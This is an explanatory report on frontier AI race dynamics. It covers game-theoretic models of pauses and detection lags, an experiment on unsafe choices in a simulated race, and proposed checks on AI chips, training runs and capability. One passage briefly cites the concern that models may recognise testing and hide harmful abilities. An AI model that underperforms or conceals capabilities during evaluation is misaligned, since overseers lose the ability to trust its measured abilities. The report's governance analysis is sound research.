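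*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, the danger a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Learning about a rival's capability most directly affects the contest and has little effect on a developer's willingness to put outsiders at risk.

### How people behave in a simulated race

All these models assume that developers calculate their best response. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play a race online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

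Each participant ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

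Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. All players could see both companies' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and previous choices.

Participants chose unsafe 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that people would be more careful at 90%. The rate was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble also did not predict their choices in the race.

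The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions. In a regression that treats each influence separately, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. The estimated effect was much smaller in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, for a player who had just chosen safe, the odds were about a third higher after a rival's unsafe choice, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p=0.057$). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

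The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The fullest regression gives these estimates for each additional step of lead:

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing unsafe |
|---|---:|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

After both players had chosen safe, a player who was behind was more likely to choose unsafe than one who was ahead. This result is barely statistically significant ($p=0.048$), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first choice ($p=0.11$). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, with more unsafe choices by players who were ahead. Players who were ahead also chose unsafe slightly more often in a simpler regression that estimates a single effect of position.

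Every player in the experiment always knew their rival's position, so it doesn't test whether that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. To test that, the researchers would have to hide progress from some pairs and compare their behavior with that of pairs who could see it. The race also had no disaster that would hit both players, and two players who both chose the unsafe option earned more in each round than two who both chose the safe one.

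*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used the same game with advanced language models as players. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's, so simulations with such models may poorly predict how human developers would respond to each other.

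## Does detecting a rival's pause sooner make it easier to stop?

Real developers can see a rival slow down and respond, but in the race models above each team chooses its precautions only once. A developer considering a pause wants to know how soon its rivals would notice, because until they pause too, it falls behind and still faces the danger they create. Faster detection usually makes a pause more attractive. But it also means each developer loses less by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops.

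### A race that ends when both firms stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same constant speed until each permanently stops. While at least one firm is still advancing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at a rate $\lambda$, called the hazard. Once both have stopped, the disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning from the technology they have.

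In the main example, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's profit rises at rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and falls at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Both firms discount future profits at rate $r$.

Once the rival has stopped, the remaining firm raises all its future profits at rate $\alpha$ by continuing, but risks losing them all at rate $\lambda$. It therefore stops as soon as $\lambda$ reaches $\alpha$.

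Suppose that both firms are still advancing when $\lambda$ reaches $\alpha$, and that each would instantly see the other stop. If one stops, the other stops immediately, for the reason just given. The first to stop therefore loses no ground and ends the danger, so neither firm has a reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with instant detection the technology never advances past this point in equilibrium, and their argument extends to more than two firms.

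The firms can still race for a long time before they stop. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$ and a hazard of $0.1e^{0.4t}$, which starts at 0.1 and grows with the technology, they stop after 4.0 units of time, when the hazard reaches $\alpha$. By then the chance that disaster has struck is 63%. Both would be better off if they could commit to stopping at 2.3, when the hazard equals $\alpha-\beta$ and the chance of disaster is 31%. They can't do this on their own, because until the hazard reaches $\alpha$, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to keep going. The public would presumably want them to stop even sooner.

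Fiercer competition moves the stopping point further out. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a market whose value grows with their technology. With one set of values, they stop by 1.0 if they always split the market equally, and by about 3.5 if a one-unit lead would win a firm 73% of the market.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Firms rarely learn of a rival's decision instantly. Let $\omega$ be the rate at which a firm discovers that its rival has stopped, so the average detection lag is $1/\omega$. To isolate the effect of this lag, Fudenberg and Koh hold the hazard constant at a level above $\alpha$, so a firm that knew its rival had stopped would stop at once.

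If current profit is 1, three simple outcomes are worth the following to a firm:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | $1/r$ |
| Both race forever | $1/(r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta)$ |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | $1/(r+\lambda+\beta)$ |

When both firms race, their profits grow at rate $\alpha-\beta$, but discounting and the risk of disaster reduce the value of those profits at rate $r+\lambda$. A firm that stops alone sees its profit shrink at rate $\beta$ while the risk of disaster continues.

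Now suppose a firm stops first, and its rival races until it finds out and then stops too. Call the value of this $V_S$. The firm earns 1 now, and at rate $\omega$ it moves to the safe outcome worth $1/r$, so

$$(r+\lambda+\beta+\omega)V_S = 1+\frac{\omega}{r},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V_S=\frac{r+\omega}{r(r+\omega+\lambda+\beta)} .$$

Stopping first is better than racing forever if $V_S$ exceeds $1/(r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta)$. Multiplying out and canceling leaves

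$$\omega>\frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}.$$

With $r=0.1$, $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, the threshold is $0.05/0.75=1/15$. If time is measured in years, stopping first is worthwhile when the average lag is under 15 years.

That is a surprisingly long time, given that a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within a year of racing. The reason is that both firms stopping is worth 10, while racing forever is worth only 1.18. At the threshold, the rival finds out before disaster strikes only one time in 16, and even that is enough to make stopping first as good as racing. (The paper also assumes that $r$ is greater than $\alpha-\beta$, which these numbers violate. The payoffs stay finite anyway, because the hazard lowers the value of racing too.)

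When firms are less patient, pauses must be detected sooner for stopping to be worthwhile. Doubling the discount rate to 0.2 halves the longest tolerable detection lag to 7.5 years, because the reward for stopping is safe profits spread over many years. Lowering the hazard to 0.6 shortens the tolerable lag to 7 years. A more dangerous technology or a higher $\beta$ makes stopping easier, because each lowers the value of an endless race by more than it hurts a firm during the lag.

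When the average lag in detecting a rival's pause is longer than the threshold, racing forever is an equilibrium. Each firm expects the other to keep racing until it learns that its rival has stopped, so neither stops and disaster is certain. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium, so slow detection doesn't make this outcome inevitable. When the lag is shorter than the threshold, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

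The firms may still hesitate, because each would prefer to stop second and keep a small lead. By Fudenberg and Koh's approximation, outlasting the rival is worth $(\alpha+\beta)/(r\omega)$, while each unit of time in which both continue lowers a firm's payoff by about $(\lambda-\alpha+\beta)/r$. If firms take about five weeks on average to detect a stop ($\omega=10$), outlasting the rival is worth 0.75 and delay lowers the payoff by 7.5 a year. A firm that holds out for much more than a tenth of a year therefore loses more than it could gain. Faster detection reduces the gain from outlasting the rival, so it shortens the race as long as both firms are sure that the other would follow.

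### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

Now suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy" and a firm with the payoffs above "rational". Let $p$ be the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. The odds, $\ell=p/(1-p)$, measure the firm's trust in its rival.

Two rational firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed moment without waiting to learn whether the other has stopped, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it finds out.

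A firm that is supposed to stop at the agreed moment may be tempted to wait for proof. It keeps advancing and stops only when it learns that its rival has stopped. If the rival did stop, waiting is worth

$$V_W=\frac{r+\omega}{r(r+\omega+\lambda-\alpha)},$$

which is less than the $1/r$ from stopping together, because the firm prolongs the danger. If the rival is crazy, though, waiting saves the firm from standing still while its rival races on. Write $V_R$ for the value of racing forever and $V_0$ for the value of stopping beside a rival that never does. Rational firms will stop together only if

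$$p\left(\frac1r-V_W\right)\ \ge\ (1-p)(V_R-V_0).$$

The left side of the condition is the loss from waiting if the rival is rational, and the right side is the loss that waiting avoids if the rival is crazy. Detecting a rival's pause sooner shortens the period of extra danger and so reduces the loss from waiting, which makes the condition harder to meet.

A firm that stops first faces a different calculation. Its gamble pays if

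$$p\,(V_S-V_R)\ \ge\ (1-p)(V_R-V_0).$$

Faster detection helps a developer that pauses first, because a rational rival follows sooner. Better detection therefore weakens the case for pausing together but strengthens the case for pausing first. Over some range, detection can be good enough to undo an agreed pause but not good enough to make any developer willing to pause first.

### The case of trust odds of 0.09

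Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with the same values of $r$, $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before and odds of 0.09, which means each firm believes there is only an 8.3% chance that the other is willing to stop.

The payoffs that follow are a calculation from the paper's formulas. If rational firms stop at once, a rational firm expects

$$0.0826\times10+0.9174\times0.741\approx1.51 .$$

If everyone races forever, it expects $1/0.85\approx1.18$. Neither figure depends on how fast news travels, but the payoffs from waiting and from going first do:

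| Detection rate per year | Average lag | Waiting for proof, if a rational rival stops at once | Stopping first, if a rational rival waits for proof |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 40 months | 1.45 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 12 months | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.75 | 1.20 |

At a detection rate of 0.3, waiting for proof that a rival has stopped yields a payoff of 1.45, less than the 1.51 from stopping at once, so rational firms can stop together. At a rate of 1, waiting yields 1.65 and each firm prefers it to stopping at once, so the agreed stop fails. No firm will stop first either, because that yields 1.07, compared with 1.18 for racing. Every equilibrium then ends in disaster.

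An agreed stop is no longer viable once the detection rate passes about 0.43 per year, an average lag of 28 months. Stopping becomes viable again only near 1.79 per year, a lag of under seven months. Between those rates, a rational firm's payoff is 1.18 instead of 1.51, about a fifth lower. Better information about conduct leaves both firms worse off there, even though it is free and reveals nothing about capability.

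However, racing was already a second equilibrium before the fall, so two firms that would have raced at a detection rate of 0.3 lose nothing when the rate rises to 1. Only firms that would otherwise have stopped together are worse off.

At detection rates above 1.79, the agreed stop doesn't come back. Instead, one firm can stop first while the other waits. At a rate of 2, the firm that stops first gets 1.20 and the one that waits gets 1.75, so each has a reason to wait for the other. Fudenberg and Koh's guarantee is also weak at this rate. It allows up to a 90% chance that two rational firms never stop, and up to 30% even with instant detection. These are upper limits, and two rational firms always stop if they can settle who goes first.

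The harm to the public depends on whether the firms are right to distrust each other. If they are, both firms are rational in fewer than 1% of cases, and disaster nearly always follows, regardless of what they can detect. If both are willing to stop but distrust each other, they are certain to avoid disaster when they stop together and certain to face it when they wait for proof.

In this example, the gap appears only if each firm gives the other between about a 7% and a 12% chance of being willing to stop. If each puts that chance at 50%, the agreed stop survives until the detection rate reaches about 10.9, an average lag of under five weeks. At that rate, stopping first is worth about 4.9, compared with 1.18 for racing, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 0.3%. Faster detection can still lower the leader's payoff slightly, but it doesn't bring back the race. In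 the model, better monitoring can therefore restart the race only when the firms deeply distrust each other.

An enforceable limit would remove the temptation to wait. Suppose each firm could sign a binding promise to stop if and only if the other signed too, and a crazy firm refused. A rational firm would then get 10 from a rational rival and 1.18 from a crazy one, or about 1.91 on average at odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational. That is more than it would get from an agreed stop without enforcement, because no firm ever stops alone. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said that they would favor a pause if every competitor joined, which is a similar promise but not an enforceable one.

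### Pauses that firms can reverse

A real developer that pauses can usually start again. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, models firms that can change speed at any time. The model has a safety threshold that rises over time, and the firms face no danger if both keep level with it, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The threshold's speed as a share of a racing firm's speed is $g$.

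Suppose the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If $\lambda$ is below this level, both do better by racing, and they can't keep up a shared slower pace. A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival doesn't slow down with it. If $\lambda$ is above this second level, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two levels, constant racing and shared pacing are both equilibria. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$ and $g=0.5$, the levels are 0.125 and 0.25.

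Firms can keep to the slower pace by threatening to race. Each paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and races forever once it sees anything else. This threat is believable between the two levels, because a firm whose rival is racing does best to race too. But it only works if each firm can detect when the other changes speed.

### Hidden models

To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company deploys a new model a fixed time $L$ after building it, and that its rival learns of the model only at deployment. A firm can then race for a time $L$ while its rival, unaware, keeps pacing. When the rival reacts, the cheating firm has a lead of $(1-g)L$, which it keeps because both firms now race at the same speed.

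With a constant hazard, their formula for the value of cheating reduces to

$$B(L)=\frac{1-e^{-aL}}{a}+\frac{e^{-aL}}{b},$$

where $a=r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta g$ and $b=r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta$. The first part is what the firm earns while its rival still paces, and the second is what it earns once both race. Continuing to pace is worth $1/[r-g(\alpha-\beta)]$. The longest lag at which firms can still sustain pacing is the one at which these values are equal.

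Keeping $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $g$ as above and setting $r=0.3$, the equation gives:

| Hazard per year when above the safety threshold | Longest lag that still sustains pacing |
|---:|---:|
| Below 0.125 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 1.2 years |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Pacing survives any lag |

At a hazard of 0.15, a firm that cheats for 1.2 years gains a lead that raises its later profits by about 16%, which just makes up for the danger it creates. The detection lag matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. In a very dangerous race, a firm wouldn't want to cheat even if its rival could never detect it. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

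The numbers in this table are illustrative, but delays of several months occur. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites OpenAI's account of spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4. At a hazard of 0.13, six months would be too long. But the delay also served a safety purpose, so telling developers to release models sooner would be a poor way to shorten the lag. A developer could instead disclose a model's capabilities while still testing it.

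Detection delays may grow if companies keep more of their models internal. Of the 20 researchers who gave that study a clear answer, half expected companies to do this with models capable of AI research, and a fifth expected public release. If such models also speed up work on their successors, pacing would fail at shorter lags than those in the table.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could report that progress. As a partial precedent, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the resulting assessment, which covered February and March 2026, came out on May 19. Even if it had recorded each company's pace, rivals who relied on it would have learned of a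 change at least seven weeks late. An evaluator shortens the lag only if it can tell the other companies about a change promptly, rather than after completing a thorough report.

### Why the two papers treat faster detection differently

The two papers agree that long lags help sustain a race. They differ on whether faster detection can backfire, and several of their assumptions differ too:

| | *Racing to Ruin* | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* |
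|---|---|---|
| Can a firm restart? | No | Yes |
| When does the danger end? | When both firms have stopped | When the safety threshold catches up with the leading firm |
| What does a firm learn late? | That its rival has stopped | How capable its rival's internal models are |
| How long is the lag? | Random, with a known average | Fixed and known |
| Might a rival refuse ever to stop? | Yes, in the version with distrust | No |
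| Can faster detection make restraint harder? | Yes, when trust is low | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper assumes firms are detecting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms start out pacing and detect when a rival speeds up. The sooner a firm can respond, the less its rival gains by cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms start out racing and detect when a rival has stopped. The sooner a firm can confirm this, the less it loses by waiting for its rival to stop. On this reading, faster detection is more useful for protecting an existing pause than for starting one.

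*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* leaves out distrust, which also matters. If it included some firms that never slow down, the others might again be tempted to wait for proof.

The ability to restart, by contrast, makes stopping first less risky, because a firm that gets no response can resume. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up and then races again. If the rival never slows down, the firm ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced all along. A trial pause could therefore let a firm find out whether a rival will follow without losing much. But a pause that is easy to end also gives the rival less assurance that it will last. Fudenberg and Koh note in the closing discussion of *Racing to Ruin* that when stops are reversible, threats to resume could either support an earlier stop or keep a race going past the limit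 that holds under instant detection.

That limit also assumes that the danger ends when the firms stop. If the technology stays dangerous after development ends, a firm weighs its gain from continuing against the growth of the hazard rather than its level. In the example where the hazard grows as $0.1e^{0.4t}$, a firm would then keep advancing forever, even if it detected instantly that its rival had stopped. Stopping would not protect it from the danger it had already created, and the added danger would never outweigh the added profit.

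Both papers assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it, but real developers don't. A rational developer that believed the hazard was below $\alpha$ would refuse to follow a rival's stop, just as the "crazy" firm does. Distrust between developers may therefore come partly from disagreement about the danger. If so, convincing evidence of the danger could do more than faster detection, because it would raise the chance that a rival is willing to stop. In the example with odds of 0.09, raising that chance from 8% to just over 12% would close the gap in which every equilibrium ends in disaster.

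The results on delay and distrust also cover only two firms. With more firms, a developer that wanted proof would have to wait for several rivals, and one holdout could keep them all in danger. Neither paper includes an inspector or a penalty, so firms can respond to what they see only by stopping, slowing down or racing.

Finally, detection is free in both models, so no firm decides whether to pay for it. The models show the effect of faster detection, which is related to cheaper monitoring but isn't the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) does include costly monitoring, along with secret advances and a time to respond that shrinks as compute grows.

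## What do proposed checks on compute and capability reveal, and to whom?

Unlike detection in Fudenberg and Koh's models, real checks on AI developers cost money, need an inspector, and usually reveal more than whether a developer has kept a rule. An inspector who confirms that a training run stayed under a limit may also learn how large the run was and how good the resulting model is. How much a developer loses by accepting the check depends on how much of this information reaches its rivals.

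### Counting and locating chips

A chip registry gives every advanced AI chip an identifier and records who owns it from manufacture to destruction. An inspector can then see roughly how much computing power each developer has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include a registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware checks for feasibility and calls registries "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no new research.

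Rivals would learn little about the largest companies from a chip registry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of them to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites, and satellites may miss a site with fewer than about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden chips are the weakest point of hardware checks, and that the problem gets worse as the compute needed to break a rule falls. Inspectors who find that a developer kept a rule can therefore vouch only for the chips they know about.

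In a location check, a server at a known place sends a chip a challenge and measures how long the reply takes. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored in its hardware. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after 2 milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that this rules out distant places without revealing the chip's exact location or the data on it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a still less intrusive version, in which chips regularly confirm that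 their neighbors are present, showing that the group has stayed together but not where it is.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that location checks would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari estimates less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. Both cite Brass and Aarne, so neither figure looks very firm. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends physical inspections to follow up leads from location checks.

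Location checks are already coming into use. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its free tool Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026). It covers about 100,000 chips, and Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. Eight months before the announcement, the US chip industry's trade association had called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". But according to a congressman cited in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026), Nvidia's representatives said in private that the company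 could do it.

Someone who saw all the results of location checks would know which region a developer's chips were in, but not whether the developer was using them to train a model. A location check also doesn't stop anyone from misusing a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund campaign page supporting the proposed US law on chip tracking, notes that the bill does not require a kill switch.

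### Going inside the data center

An on-site inspector photographs the equipment and compares the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the owner's records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective but the most invasive of the ten they compare. Because inspections take a lot of labor, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and suspicious cases.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe two cheaper substitutes. An inspector can direct staff around the building over live video, though video is easier to fake. The inspector can also pick a chip at random and require the owner to send it to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald rate these random returns as highly effective too, and the returns reveal far less because nobody enters the building. They should cause little disruption, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that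 operators already replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Nobody has yet used the method to enforce export controls.

Physical inspection can still fail. US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro staged dummy servers in place of equipment that had already gone to China. Inspectors can make such deception harder, but not impossible, by testing whether equipment works.

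Developers worry more about what an honest inspector sees. An inspector visiting a data center sees how the owner connects and cools its chips, and whether it is making room for more. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets.

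Many of the ideal technical methods for verifying AI agreements do not work yet, but inspectors can often use physical access instead, which is more intrusive (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a proposed agreement led by the United States and China. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later allow fewer inspections. A verification scheme that started tomorrow would therefore probably reveal more to inspectors than one that started in five years.

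### Checking what the chips did

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power the chips draw. Ansari reports that software using this kind of data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to disguise it. Even that accuracy produces many false alarms if training runs are rare. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs.

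A record of all the data that enters and leaves a data center would give stronger evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the data center's external connection that computes a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from it. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.

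Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and the developer must send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data fits both the hash and what the developer declared, without showing the data to the inspector. If a developer misreports a fraction $p$ of its records, a random sample of $k$ records catches at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

Sampling is much better at catching large violations than small ones. With 3,200 samples, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports one record in 1,000, however much traffic there is. If the developer misreports only one in 10,000, the chance falls to 27%.

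Cankaya and colleagues have specified a demonstration device but not yet built it. They expect it to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a small sum for parts. The developer would also have to store its data for as long as the agreement required. Because the device monitors only the connection to the outside, it would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out unnoticed, but it would not directly prevent the run.

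A developer can make a training run checkable by saving copies of the model at regular intervals and recording which data it used between them. An inspector then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches and checks whether each one produces the next saved copy. This gives good evidence of how the model was trained, but it shows the inspector saved models and data that are among the developer's most valuable secrets. One proposed solution is to repeat the work on a neutral computer that both sides trust. Ansari judges that such methods still need research, as do chips that count their own operations in a way the owner can't alter. Those chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

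Compute thresholds are amounts of computation, measured in total arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which a ban or extra duties apply. The European Union's AI Act puts additional duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. They would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored building. Running at about half their top speed of roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second each, 16 H100s would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in two weeks but need four years to reach $10^{24}$.

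Existing thresholds are cheap to administer because they rely on figures that developers report themselves. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to confirm those figures. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. A developer can improve a model after its main training run or train it on a stronger model's outputs, and methods improve each year, so the same compute produces more capable models. A rival that learned the size of a training run would know roughly what the developer had spent, but would still have to guess how capable the model was.

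### Testing models and auditing companies

Capability tests reveal the most about a developer's position because they measure a model's performance directly. Outside evaluators such as METR already test frontier models, usually on terms the developer sets. A test can also give too low a score, so a score below a limit is weaker evidence than a score above it. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide harmful abilities.

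Audits are broader. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would examine the inside of models, how a company trains them and divides its compute, and its records of safety decisions. They would also interview staff. The proposal distinguishes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second, which gives auditors more access to internal information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

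An auditor at the higher levels would see nearly everything a competitor wants to know. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. They also suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

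### Asking the people who do the work

Some violations leave little trace in hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Inspectors could hardly find every cluster of that size, so verifying restrictions on research has to rely partly on people.

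Whistleblowers could tell inspectors about projects the inspectors didn't know existed. Scher's model is the reward program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviews are more orderly, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to question staff. Inspectors could also work full time inside AI companies, as they have at US nuclear power plants since 1978. A lighter option is for at least five employees from different divisions to regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way.

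It is hard to limit what whistleblowers and interviewed engineers reveal. A whistleblower who reports a secret project may have to explain what is new about it, and an engineer may accidentally reveal a method in an interview. Scher therefore also considers having an AI system read a company's code and report only findings about violations. Inspectors would need to know that the system had read the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

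### What each check would show

The third column of this table assumes that a rival learns everything the inspector sees.

| Check | What the inspector sees | What a rival could infer if told | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips each developer owns | The most compute it could be using | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Location check | Roughly where each chip is | Which regions its data centers are in | Nvidia has a tool and plans to require it for some customers |
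| On-site inspection | Chips, building layout and inventory records | The size and design of its clusters, and whether they are growing | In use for export controls |
| Record of data-center traffic | Hashes, and whether samples match what the developer declared | Perhaps how busy the data center is | A design |
| Check on a training run | The run's size, data and methods, unless a neutral facility does the checking | How large its next model is, and part of how it makes it | Needs research |
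| Compute threshold | The number of operations that the developer reports | Roughly what it spends on training | In force, without independent measurement |
| Outside capability test | Scores, and sometimes the model's reasoning | Where it stands in the race | In use, mostly on developers' terms |
| Audit | Internal models, use of compute, safety decisions | Its position, plans and weaknesses | Basic audits are feasible, but the most reliable ones are not |
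| Interviews and whistleblowing | Whatever staff know and are willing to tell | Almost anything, including secret projects | Common in other fields |

The checks that reveal the least about a developer's position, such as registries and location checks, also give the least evidence about its conduct. Traffic records would be the main exception, if they work as planned.

### What "rule kept" tells a rival

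Inspectors could report whether a developer has kept a rule without revealing exactly where it stands in the race. For example, they could confirm that a company stopped training in March without disclosing how good its models were at the time. For a rule about capability itself, they could report only that a model is below the limit, not its score. But rivals can still learn a good deal from a yes-or-no answer if they were unsure what it would be.

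Suppose a rule forbids any model that scores above 100 on some test. Developer B's best model scores 92. B thinks developer A's best model is equally likely to score anywhere from 80 to 120, and considers the race close if the two scores are within 10 points. The race is therefore close if A's model scores between 82 and 102, which B thinks has a probability of 20/40, or 50%.

An inspector now reports only that A has kept the rule. B can rule out every score above 100, and 18 of the remaining 20 points are in the close range, so the probability of a close race rises to 90%. If the inspector reports a violation instead, the probability falls to 10%. With the payoffs of the two-developer game, B holds back at 50% as long as it expects A to do the same, but at 90% it rushes regardless of what it expects A to do. A report that A has complied could therefore start a race even if it doesn't reveal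 A's score.

The effect depends on where the limit is:

| Limit | Chance that A is below it | Chance of a close race after "rule kept" | Chance of a close race after "rule broken" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 110 | 75% | 67% | 0% |
| 118 | 95% | 53% | 0% |
| 120 or more | 100% | 50% | No such report |

A report that everybody expected reveals nothing new. In this example, B would still hold back after a clean report if the limit were 118, but not if it were 110. But regulators can't choose a limit only for its effect on secrecy, because a limit far above every existing model does nothing for safety until a developer approaches it.

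Checking a developer against several limits reveals more than checking it against one. If separate duties begin at 90, 100 and 110, and inspectors report which apply to A, B can place a score between 90 and 110 within a 10-point band. Repeated reports also reveal more, because when a developer first crosses a limit, everyone who sees that report learns its score at about that date.

A rule can also let developers exceed the limit if they take extra precautions. Inspectors would then report "rule kept" for a developer at 85 or for one at 115 with the required safeguards. If B expects A to comply at any level, the report leaves B's estimate at 50%. B learns that A complied but nothing about A's capability, as long as the inspectors don't disclose which part of the rule A satisfied. This doesn't work if the rule bans all models above the limit.

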